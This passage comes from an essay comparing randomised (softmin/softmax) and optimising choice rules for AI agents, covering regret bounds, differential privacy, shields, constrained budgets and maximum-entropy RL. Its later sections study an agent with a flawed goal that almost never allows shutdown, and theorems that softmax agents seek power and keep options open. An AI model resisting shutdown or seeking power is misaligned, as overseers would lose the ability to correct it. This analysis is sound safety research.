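After asking the questions, this person takes the action that looks best, without randomising. Their choices seem random only because the answers leave some doubt. They can also ignore an action they know to be a duplicate, and they never take one they know is worse than another in every case. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures of information cost lead to other choice rules, so the exponential form comes from measuring the cost with entropy.

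Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the fact that deciding takes effort. An antelope that considered every escape route before running would be eaten. They assume that narrowing the possibilities has a cost, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that reaching a less likely event has a higher cost. The cost of reaching an event of probability p must then be −ln(p)/β, so each halving of the possibilities adds ln 2/β. An agent that starts from habits π0 and weighs this cost against the gain q(a) from each action a will choose a with probability proportional to π0(a)exp(βq(a)), which is the formula for softmin with a reference distribution. The parameter β measures the agent's resources. It has none when β is zero, and they become unlimited as β goes to infinity.

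Ortega and Braun's agent can choose exactly as Pitis's does and still value its situation differently. Pitis adds a bonus for randomness, whereas Ortega and Braun subtract a penalty for departing from habit, so their agent never values a set of actions above the best action in it. A soft planner with β = 10 values the room with ten exits at 1.13. An agent penalised for departing from a uniform habit values that room at only 0.9, so it would favour the room with one exit worth 1.

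Both accounts of limited information explain why a person, or a program short of time, might behave like a softmax agent. They give no reason to add randomness to the choices of a robot that has already calculated its scores. By then the robot has the information, and finding the lowest of four numbers is no harder than drawing from a softmin distribution.

### Opponents who know the rule

The averaging argument assumes that the world doesn't respond to how the agent chooses, but an opponent may. Suppose an agent picks one of N actions in each of T rounds. Before each pick, an opponent who knows the agent's rule gives every action a loss between 0 and 1. If the rule is deterministic, the opponent can predict the pick and give that action a loss of 1 and all the others 0.

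With four actions and 1,000 rounds, the agent then loses 1,000. The four actions' losses also add up to 1,000, so at least one action has a total loss of 250 or less. The agent's regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single action, is therefore at least 750.

A random agent can do much better, because the opponent knows the probabilities but not the draw. The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, applies softmin to each action's total loss so far. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give the standard bound on its expected regret:

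regret ≤ ln(N)/β + βT/8.

The proof compares each round's expected loss with a soft minimum, −(1/β) · ln Σ p(a)exp(−βℓ(a)), where ℓ(a) is the loss of action a in that round. The sum of the soft minima over all rounds exceeds the best action's total loss by at most ln(N)/β. By Hoeffding's lemma, the expected loss in each round is at most β/8 above the soft minimum.

The first term is large when β is low, because the agent is slow to favour good actions. The second is large when β is high, because the agent overreacts to recent losses and the opponent can exploit this. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes the same trade-off between fast learning and stability. The two terms are equal at β = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

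regret ≤ √(T ln N/2).

For four actions and 1,000 rounds, β is 0.105 and the expected regret is at most 26.3, compared with at least 750 for any deterministic rule. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the bound requires only that the losses be bounded, and no algorithm can achieve a bound that grows more slowly.

As β goes to infinity, softmin becomes follow-the-leader, a rule that always takes the action with the lowest total loss so far. This rule can do badly with only two actions. Suppose one has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After each round, the leader is the action that will lose the next one, so the rule loses almost every round, while always taking either action would lose only about half of them.

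Follow-the-leader is often the better rule when no opponent is choosing the losses. If each round's losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and one action is best on average, follow-the-leader's regret stops growing, while the regret of algorithms built for the worst case typically keeps growing in proportion to √T. De Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop algorithm alternates between the two approaches. Its regret is within a constant factor of follow-the-leader's, and it keeps the worst-case protection.

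### Why a mistaken score is a different problem

Exponential weights would suit a robot whose routes a thief is studying. Unlike a thief, a fixed error in a danger score doesn't respond to the robot's probabilities, so a mixture's expected loss is again the average of its routes' losses, and some single route is at least as good as any mixture. The error can also leave out a harm entirely. Regret counts only the losses that the agent observes, so the algorithm can then have low regret while doing that harm on nearly every trip.

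Exponential weights doesn't stay random in such a world either, because it multiplies β by a total that keeps growing. Suppose route A's recorded loss is 0.1 lower than route B's on every trip. After 1,000 trips at β = 0.105, the totals differ by 100 and the robot is about 37,000 times as likely to take A as B. If A's advantage is an error in the score, the robot will almost certainly act on that error.

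Some results allow for false losses. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) cites a bound for exponential weights that grows with C, the total amount of corruption in the losses. The bound is useful if the corruption is occasional. But a score that is wrong by 0.2 on every trip adds 200 to C over 1,000 trips, and C keeps growing in proportion to the number of trips.

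Random choice can still spread the risk. Suppose two routes have equal scores, but one of them does hidden harm on every trip and nobody knows which. A robot that picks one route and keeps to it does harm on either none or all of its 1,000 trips, while one that tosses a coin before each trip does harm on about 500. The expected number of harmful trips is 500 in both cases, so randomness helps only if 1,000 harmful trips are more than twice as bad as 500, or if early harm would lead someone to correct the score.

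### A guarantee from a bounded inverse temperature

In differential privacy, the study of how to publish results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it, a formal guarantee depends on keeping β low. The exponential mechanism picks a result r with probability proportional to exp(εu(r)/(2Δ)), where u(r) is the result's quality score, Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score, and ε sets how strong the privacy is. This is softmax with β = ε/(2Δ). Adding or removing one person's data changes each exponential, and their sum, by a factor of at most exp(ε/2), so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most exp(ε).

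As *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) recounts, McSherry and Talwar saw that this could also help design auctions, because a bidder whose bid barely affects the outcome has little to gain from lying.

The same arithmetic limits the effect of errors in a safety score. If every score is within Δ of the truth, softmin gives each action a probability within a factor of exp(2βΔ) of its probability under the correct scores. At β = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the factor is at most 1.49. Argmin has no such limit. Raising A's score by 0.1 and lowering B's by 0.1 makes the robot switch from always taking A to always taking B. Under softmin at β = 2, the same errors only lower A's probability from 43% to 35% and raise B's from 35% to 43%.

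The guarantee is useful when errors in the score are small. At β = 2, the factor is already 55 if the score can be wrong by 1, and if the score can miss damage of 1,000, the limit is too large to be useful. The guarantee also compares the robot only with a softmin robot that has the correct scores, and at β = 2 that robot still takes the dangerous route on 6% of its trips.

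## The view that agents should optimise and put safety in constraints

If a robot sometimes takes a route that its program has marked as dangerous, the simplest remedy is to forbid that route. Critics of softmin apply the same reasoning to every known danger. They think designers should build their knowledge of dangers into the score or into explicit rules, and then let the agent take the best remaining action.

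### Why a sound score never calls for randomness

In a fully observed decision process, the agent always knows which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the action. If there are finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state.

To prove this, let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward available from state s. Let g(s, a) be the gap between V*(s) and the optimal value of action a, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. For any policy π that starts in state s₀,

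V*(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = Eπ[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ·g(s₁, a₁) + γ²·g(s₂, a₂) + … ].

A policy falls short of the best possible total by the discounted sum of its actions' gaps. No gap is negative, so no policy can beat one that takes a best action in every state. A random policy can match it only by randomising among actions tied for best. If the warehouse robot faces the same four routes on every trip, softmin at β = 10 loses 0.029 per trip, or a discounted total of 2.9 at γ = 0.99.

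The two cases where randomness helped, a driver with no memory and an opponent who adapts, break the theorem's assumptions. An agent with incomplete information still needs no randomness if it remembers what it has seen, because it can treat its beliefs about the hidden facts as its state.

Designers can account for doubt about a score by adjusting the score itself. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that route A crosses an unmapped packing floor, where the loss would be 50. That adds 0.5 to A's expected loss, so argmin now takes route B every time. Softmin at β = 10 would still take A on 73% of trips with the old scores, and the rate falls to 2% only after the same correction.

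Softmin cannot make this kind of distinction by itself, because it gives two actions with the same loss the same probability, even if one loss was estimated from a thousand trips and the other was a guess. But Heitzig's case for softmin concerns omissions that nobody has thought of, which a designer cannot correct for.

Choosing at random can also be better if the designer cares about the worst case instead of the average. Suppose one candidate score gives two actions losses of 0 and 1, and another gives them losses of 1 and 0. Either action alone has a worst-case expected loss of 1, while a coin toss between them has 0.5. The right odds depend on how the candidate scores disagree, and the softmin formula does not use that information.

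### What full support costs over many steps

Softmin gives every available action some probability, including actions that the agent correctly scores as terrible. If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

After about 46,000 steps the chance is 99%. At β = 10, the robot has only a 0.003% chance of taking the dangerous route D on each trip, but a 28% chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 trips. This matters most when a single unsafe action can cause irreversible harm.

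Raising β reduces the risk quickly. If an action's loss exceeds the lowest available loss by d, its probability per step is at most exp(−βd), so setting β = ln(T/δ)/d keeps the chance of choosing it at least once in T steps below δ. For route D, with 10,000 trips and a limit of 1%, this gives β = 13.8. The robot then still takes A on 80% of trips and B on 20%, so softmin can make a known danger very unlikely while keeping some randomness between good options.

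However, the designer has to know the gap d and the number of steps T in advance, and must raise β further if there are many bad actions. Closing route D needs none of this information and brings the risk from D to zero.

### How refusals vary with temperature

Language models, which apply a temperature when choosing each token, offer some indirect evidence. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters made the same refusal decisions across five random seeds. The average rate at which their decisions flipped between runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

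A model at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, so the flips there probably come from small numerical differences between runs or from errors in judging the answers. The flips at higher temperatures are not necessarily all for the worse, since a model may also refuse something it would have answered at temperature 0.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measured safety failures directly, by sending models the same prompts many times. Failures became more common as the temperature rose, but about 5.5% of responses were failures even at temperature 0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same figure, apparently from the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence. It warns that three or fewer samples per prompt can miss failures, whereas *The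 Instability of Safety* recommends at least three.

These results are consistent with the full-support objection, but they also show the limits of hard optimisation. If a model's most likely answer to a prompt is harmful, the model will almost certainly give that answer at temperature 0. Sampling would sometimes produce a refusal, but a user can repeat the prompt. If 1% of draws are harmful, someone who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The comparison with softmin is loose because a model's token probabilities come from its training and don't measure danger.

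### When one option scores far above the rest

Softmin gives every action some probability, which means bad actions get too much when the score is right. When the score is badly wrong, softmin can instead give the safe action almost no probability. If two options' scores differ by d, the chance of taking the worse-scoring one is 1/(1 + exp(βd)). Suppose an agent with a flawed goal rates avoiding shutdown 20 units better than allowing it. At β = 1 it allows shutdown about twice in a billion decisions, so in practice it behaves like a maximiser.

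Such gaps grow as an agent plans further ahead. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step while it is running and nothing once it is off. With γ = 0.9, staying on is worth 10, and the agent at β = 1 allows shutdown about once in 22,000 decisions. With γ = 0.99 and the same temperature and reward per step, staying on is worth 100, and the probability of allowing shutdown falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

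Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. The agent with a gap of 20 allows shutdown even 10% of the time only if β is lowered to 0.11. At that setting, it picks the better of two ordinary actions that differ by 1 in score only 53% of the time. However low β is, a softmin agent with two options will never choose the worse-scoring one more than half the time.

Some defenders of softmax reply that the gaps would be smaller in practice, because estimates of the distant future are very uncertain and a capable planner should not trust small differences between them. These defenders also expect small mistakes in the goal to matter less as the agent looks further ahead, because almost any goal is then best served by keeping many options open.

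But this reply depends on how the agent estimates values, not on how it chooses actions. An argmin agent with the same cautious estimates would see the same small gaps between actions. Keeping options open isn't necessarily safe either, because it may give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

### Agents that keep their options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that softmax agents tend to seek power, as maximisers do. Earlier work by Turner and others showed that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli extend this result to any rule that chooses among outcomes based only on their expected utilities, including softmax at any temperature.

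*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives an example with playing cards. Box A holds a diamond, and box B holds a heart and a spade. The agent may take one card. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the cards in six ways. A maximiser takes a card from box B in four of the six, because the best card is in box B twice as often as in box A.

A softmax agent takes a card from box B with an average probability of 2/3 at every temperature. To see why, let w₁₀, w₅ and w₀ be the probabilities that softmax gives to the cards worth 10, 5 and 0. These depend on β but always add up to 1. The diamond has each of the three utilities in two of the six assignments, so its average probability is

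(2w₁₀ + 2w₅ + 2w₀)/6 = 1/3.

That leaves 2/3 for box B. Each of the table's middle columns covers two of the six assignments and gives the probability of choosing from box B.

| β | Diamond worth 0 | Diamond worth 5 | Diamond worth 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 81.4% | 69.3% | 49.4% | 66.7% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 66.7% |
| infinite (argmax) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

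Changing the temperature changes which utilities lead the agent to box B, but not how often it goes there on average. When β is below about 0.096, the agent favours box B under all six assignments, even when the best card is in box A. If box B held 999 cards instead of two, the agent would go there 99.9% of the time on average. In the analogy with shutdown, box A stands for being switched off, and box B stands for everything the agent could still bring about if it stays on.

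The general theorem relies on swapping utilities between items. Suppose some utility function makes the agent more likely to choose from box A than from box B. If the diamond and the heart swap utilities, the heart gets the probability that the diamond had, and the agent now favours box B. Swapping the diamond and the spade does the same. Each utility function that favours the smaller set therefore leads to two others that favour the larger one, and these are all different. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

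The argument also covers agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, agents that draw a few outcomes and take the best, quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, and even agents that minimise utility.

### When the agent chooses in steps

The 2/3 average assumes that the agent applies softmax to the cards themselves. A Boltzmann-rational agent that picks a box first would value each box by its best card and apply softmax to those two values. Its average probability of choosing box B is 2/3 when β is large, 58% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0, where it picks between the two boxes at random. A soft planner gives box B extra value for holding two cards, which brings the average back to exactly 2/3. Randomness at each step can therefore weaken the tendency in a Boltzmann-rational agent but not in a soft planner.

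Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction between choosing actions and choosing outcomes, using the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose that four of the player's five initial actions led to death and only climbing down the ladder led to survival. A rule that treats the five actions alike would then usually lead to death, while most reward functions over later outcomes would still favour climbing down. They consider choosing among actions less worrying than choosing among outcomes, but also less useful.

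### What counting utility functions can show

Counting possible utility functions doesn't show which of them an agent will have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this objection to the earlier theorem about optimal agents. Thorstad considers someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, greatly increases the share of possible rearrangements of these values that favour a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that the person will have such values.

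This defends a maximiser with good values better than it defends a softmax agent, which can be more likely to choose one of many bad options than a good one. At β = 0.01, a softmax agent with these values has a 73% chance of helping, which falls to 63% when blackmail and murder are added to the list.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, so designers could make agents safer just by adding harmless states. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

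Because softmax gives extra probability to duplicate actions, the trick would work on a softmax agent even if it knew the states were equivalent. If β = 1 and staying on is worth 5 more than shutting down, listing 1,000 equivalent ways to shut down instead of one raises the chance of shutdown from 0.7% to 87%.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that anyone will build agents that seek power over people. But their theorem shows that raising the temperature is not a general way to remove the tendency to keep options open.

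### Heitzig's reply

Heitzig accepts that the counting argument applies to maximisers, satisficers and quantilizers. But he doubts that it covers every design based on expected utility, because it seems to assume that the agent chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. His own agents choose among adequate policies using explicit safety criteria, which he prefers to plain randomisation. These criteria could include measures of the agent's power.

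The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including softmax, and does not assume a uniform draw. Heitzig's claim about his own designs is better supported, because a safety criterion can depend on what an outcome is as well as on its utility. When utilities are swapped between outcomes, a penalty for having power still applies to the outcomes that give power, so the swapping argument no longer works.

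Suppose the agent with the cards receives a penalty of 6 for taking a card from box B. A maximiser then chooses box B in only two of the six assignments, when the diamond is worth 0, so its average chance of choosing B falls from 67% to 33%. For a softmax agent at β = 1, the average falls to 42%. The penalty reverses the tendency in both agents but works less well in the softmax agent.

Heitzig's reply therefore succeeds because of the safety criteria, not the softmin draw. This supports the critics' view that designers should state what they want to avoid. Relying on the safety criteria also means that his designs need a good measure of power. Heitzig acknowledges that such measures can be hard to compute in complex environments, but suggests that approximations may be good enough.

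### Removing actions before choosing

The most direct way to prevent a known harm is to remove the actions that cause it before the agent chooses. A program that does this, often called a shield, needs to look ahead, because waiting to block the last harmful action may be too late. If a robot cannot stop on a ramp that ends where people are packing boxes, the shield has to keep it off the ramp.

A shield can find the permitted actions by working backwards from the rule:

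1. Start with every state that does not itself break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat the removal until the set stops shrinking.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the set.

The second step removes the ramp, so the robot may not turn onto it. If the robot starts inside the final set and the model of its surroundings is right, it never breaks the rule. It can then use argmin over the permitted actions with no risk from the forbidden ones.

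Few real actions are certain to be safe, so requiring certainty may leave the agent with no permitted actions. A designer can instead permit actions whose chance of harm is below some limit, but the risk then compounds over many actions again. A limit on the chance of harm over the whole task would be more useful.

A shield also stops only the dangers that its designers have described, so it would permit the drivers' shortcut across the unmapped packing floor.

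### Budgets for harm

Some harms, such as wear on a floor, are acceptable in small amounts. A constrained decision process handles these by keeping reward and harm separate. The agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total harm within a budget.

The best policy may then have to be random. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a harm of 1, or a slow route, with a reward of 4 and no harm, and its budget for expected harm is 0.3. A deterministic policy has to take the slow route. A policy that takes the fast route 30% of the time and the slow route otherwise stays within the budget and gets an average reward of 5.8. The earlier theorem does not apply here because the budget limits the policy as a whole instead of giving each action a fixed score.

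Optimising under constraints needs far less randomness than softmin uses. With a finite number of states and a fixed starting point, an agent with one budget needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. With k budgets, it needs at most k actions beyond one for each state it visits. This is because the problem can be written as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The program has one equation for each state and one limit for each budget, and some optimal solution uses no more actions than there are equations and limits combined.

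The odds are also set so that the expected harm exactly equals the budget. If the designer instead subtracts 6 times the harm from the reward, both routes score 4. Softmax then takes each half the time at any temperature, so the expected harm is 0.5, which is over the budget.

A budget for expected harm still allows some harm. In the example, the robot takes the harmful route on 30% of its trips, and it can do so several times in a row. If a single occurrence is unacceptable, the budget has to be zero, which amounts to removing every action that risks a recognised harm.

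### What defenders concede by filtering first

Sparsemax keeps some randomness but gives poor actions no probability. Its rule is

p(a) = max(0, τ − βL(a)/2),

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, the worse one gets no probability once its loss is at least 2/β higher. At β = 2, a gap of 1 is enough.

Unlike a fixed limit on the loss, this cut-off depends on which other routes are available. If the limit is 0.8, the robot never takes D, even if no other route is open. The designer then has to give the robot a safe alternative, such as waiting.

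Softmin can be combined with a fixed limit. SatisfIA offers a version of this, in which the agent filters actions by some criteria and then draws from the rest by another. If the robot removes route D and then applies softmin at β = 2, it takes A on 46% of trips, B on 37% and C on 17%. Removing D lowers its expected loss from 0.17 to 0.12 and ensures that it never takes D, however many trips it makes.

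Defenders of softmin who filter actions before sampling give up full support. They accept that an action known to be unacceptable should have zero probability, and that a hard rule ensures this better than a low temperature. As with SatisfIA's filters, they also lose any protection that randomness gave against errors in the filter.

After filtering, the remaining argument for softmin concerns dangers that neither the filter nor the score accounts for. If route A has such a danger, argmin takes that route on every trip, while softmin at β = 2 takes it on 46%. If the danger is on route C instead, argmin never takes that route, while softmin takes it on 17% of trips. The case for softmin therefore depends on whether such dangers tend to be in the actions with the best scores.

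## Whether entropy makes sequential control more robust or less

An agent that acts over many steps has to cope with disturbances as well as errors in its scores. Someone may leave a pallet in the warehouse robot's usual aisle, or a wheel may slip. Many researchers expect agents to cope better if training rewards them for keeping their actions random. This approach, maximum entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning, is soft planning learned by trial and error. Its best-known algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC).

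The usual argument that entropy makes control more robust is that it encourages variety. A robot that has learned only one route fails if something blocks that route, but a robot that has learned many will sometimes pick one that is still open.

### A game against an opponent

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this idea into a theorem about a game. The agent picks a policy, and an opponent who knows the policy then alters the rewards, within a permitted set of alterations, to minimise the agent's expected total reward.

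For a single decision at β = 1, the set contains every altered reward function r̃ for which

ln Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and ε is the opponent's budget. The lowest expected reward the opponent can force on a policy p is then its ordinary expected reward plus H(p) − ε. Since ε is the same for every policy, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is softmax.

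One of their examples has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The smallest budget that keeps the original rewards in the set is ln 2, or 0.69. With that budget, an opponent who takes 0.5 off one action's reward must add at least 1.05 to the other's, and can never take more than 0.69 off either.

| Policy | Chance of the better action | Expected reward, unaltered | Expected reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
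| Argmax | 100% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The opponent subtracts the full 0.69 from the value of the action that an argmax agent always picks. Its best alteration against a softmax agent makes both actions worth 1.62.

A larger budget lowers every row of the last column by the same amount, so softmax stays ahead of argmax by 0.31, which is small if the opponent can take 1,000 off a reward. The advantage is at most ln|A|/β. For the warehouse robot, the advantage is 0.42 at β = 2 and 0.03 at β = 10. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the agent becomes robust only when entropy has a relatively large weight, which means a low β.

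Over many steps, the budget limits the expected total of the opponent's changes along the agent's path, so the opponent can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a kind of converse. For any set of possible rewards, there is a reward function whose MaxEnt policy has the best worst case over that set. However, finding that function requires solving the worst-case problem first.

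### When the opponent alters the dynamics

The opponent may instead alter the dynamics, meaning the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state. To get a guarantee here, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) · ln r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

where T is the number of steps, every r(s, a) is positive, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The entropy term favours places that are already unpredictable, where the opponent has less to exploit. The agent's MaxEnt score on this reward then gives a lower limit on what it will earn under any dynamics in the set.

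Altered dynamics p̃ use up part of the budget at each state on the agent's path, equal to

ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a)

with the sum (or integral) running over all actions and next states. The expected total along the path must not exceed ε, and ε is at least the total entropy of the agent's policy along the path. A more random policy therefore has a guarantee against a larger set.

The ratio is large when the opponent makes a likely transition rare, and infinite when it makes a possible transition impossible. So the set can include a slippery floor, but not a wall across an aisle that used to be open.

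The pessimistic reward is hard to compute unless the noise is the same everywhere, which makes the entropy term a constant that the agent can ignore. Eysenbach and Levine also point out that MaxEnt isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on, because the guarantee applies to a different reward. They leave open whether the guarantee extends to the sets of disturbances that control engineers normally use.

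### The 2021 experiments

Eysenbach and Levine ran experiments that went beyond what the theorem covers. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The MaxEnt agent often went round it, while an agent with ordinary training almost always hit it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents nearly always succeeded with small shifts. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the MaxEnt agent still succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did.

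The weight on entropy mattered, as the theory predicts. When the puck was knocked aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest weight coped with the bigger knocks. On tasks where the robot's mass changed after training, a MaxEnt agent with a large weight did at least about as well as two methods designed for robustness.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy was a poor substitute for MaxEnt training. In a navigation task with penalised red zones, the MaxEnt agent moved precisely near the zones and more randomly once past them, and it often got round a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but only by entering the red zones.

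Their test of altered rewards is weaker evidence. They scored each agent on r(s, a) − ln π(a | s), where π is the agent's policy, because this is the worst reward in the set. The average of that score is the MaxEnt objective, so the MaxEnt agent was tested on what it had trained to maximise.

### Keeping away from the edge

A high return after a disturbance doesn't guarantee that the agent has avoided harm. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether agents stay out of states they must never enter, such as the bottom of a cliff, when noise disturbs their actions.

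Suppose an agent on a grid can normally move in four directions, but a fence blocks the move that would take it over a cliff. Next to the cliff it has only three moves, so its action entropy there is at most ln 3, or 1.10, instead of ln 4, or 1.39. This lowers the value a soft planner assigns to positions beside the cliff, so the agent tends to stay away from them. At higher temperatures it stays further away and takes longer to reach its target.

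Most real cliffs have no fence, so Massiani and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for falling. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the agent's most likely action in each state is the same as it would be with the fence. But the agent still has some chance of stepping off the cliff at any finite penalty. A high enough temperature makes any fixed penalty too small, so designers who raise the temperature have to raise the penalty too.

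Because of this, Massiani and colleagues removed the randomness after training, so the agents always took the most likely action. They trained the agents without noise and then ran each one 100 times at each of several noise levels. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood much stronger noise.

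Simulated one-legged hoppers also became more robust at higher temperatures, but they moved more slowly. Some stood still, which Massiani and colleagues call arguably the most robust behaviour.

These agents used soft planning but chose their final actions by argmax. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) also evaluated the policy using its mean action, and found that this could perform better than sampling. Both results support rewarding entropy during training, but not drawing the final action at random.

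### When only a few actions will do

The entropy bonus that keeps an agent away from a cliff can also make it miss the only good option. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a toy problem in which each action is a number from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if its next action is between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always gets −1.

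With a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 1, the soft values of heading for each state are:

- good state: 0.99 × ln(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) = −0.603
- bad state: 0.99 × ln(2e⁻¹) = −0.304

The agent therefore prefers the bad state because of the entropy bonus, not because it would do badly in the good state, where softmax misses the narrow range only about once in 150 million tries. Spreading actions over the range of width 0.2 there gives an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61 (entropy can be negative for continuous actions). In the bad state the agent can use the whole range, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The difference of 2.30 outweighs the difference of 2 in reward.

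| Agent at β = 1 | Chance of heading for the good state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft planner | 43% | −0.15 |
| Softmax over ordinary values | 88% | 0.76 |
| Argmax over ordinary values | 100% | 1.00 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, it settled on the bad state almost every time. SAC usually draws its actions from a single bell-shaped curve, and training centred the curve in the wrong half of the action range. PPO, another widely used algorithm, ran without an entropy bonus and learned to head for the good state.

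The soft planner prefers the good state once β is above 1.15. More generally, suppose only a fraction w of the actions work in one state, while in another every action gives the same result. The entropy bonus then outweighs a difference in reward of d when

ln(1/w) > βd.

Robots with many joints are especially vulnerable to this problem. If eight joints must each be within the right tenth of their range, only one action in 100 million works. The entropy bonus then outweighs reward differences of up to 18.4 at β = 1, and up to 1.84 at β = 10.

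### Adding traps to any problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that someone can add such a trap to any decision problem with continuous actions. The construction has four steps:

1. Pick a state, and insert a new state between it and each state that can follow it.
2. Divide the actions in each new state into two ranges. One leads on to the original next state, and the other ends the task with a reward of the designer's choice.
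3. Choose the widths of the ranges and the final reward so that the new state has whatever soft value the designer wants.
4. Add a reward for passing through, to make up for the discounting of the extra step, so that the ordinary optimum stays the same.

A new state can have a high soft value because it offers a wide range of actions that end the task badly, although an ordinary maximiser would never take any of them. By setting these soft values, the designer can make a MaxEnt agent follow any policy at the original state. Doing this at every state makes the best MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. Better exploration or longer training wouldn't help, because the result concerns the policy that training is meant to find.

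This result is consistent with the bound ln|A|/(β(1−γ)) on a soft planner's reward loss, because that bound assumes a limited number of actions, while here the designer can make one range as narrow as necessary compared with the other. The designer also knows β before building the traps. The theorem therefore shows that no β is safe for every problem, but it does not show how often real problems contain such traps.

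### Vehicles, quadrotors and hoppers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic tasks by comparing SAC with PPO in six simulated environments, using five random seeds. SAC did worse at steering a fast wheeled vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm (Acrobot), getting round a wall (Obstacle2D) and making a one-legged robot hop forward (Hopper).

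The quadrotor results fit the explanation that precise control is the problem. SAC learned well with a simplified model where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors separately. PPO succeeded in that setting.

SAC and PPO differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a second network inside SAC to estimate ordinary values from the same data. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its track, the soft values were higher for steering further off, because the agent could act freely in the states that followed. The ordinary values were higher for braking and steering back, which is what PPO did.

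The same distortion helped in the other tasks. In Obstacle2D, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal earned an immediate reward. SAC kept trying other actions and found a way round. In Hopper, SAC leaned forward at a point in training when the ordinary values favoured a steadier pose, and this risky move later led to higher rewards.

A variant called SAC-AdaEnt gives more direct evidence. At each state, it samples several actions and compares their soft and ordinary values. If the two differ too much, it updates the policy there using the ordinary values. The table gives average returns with standard deviations; higher returns are better.

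| Task | SAC, fixed temperature | SAC, automatic temperature | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

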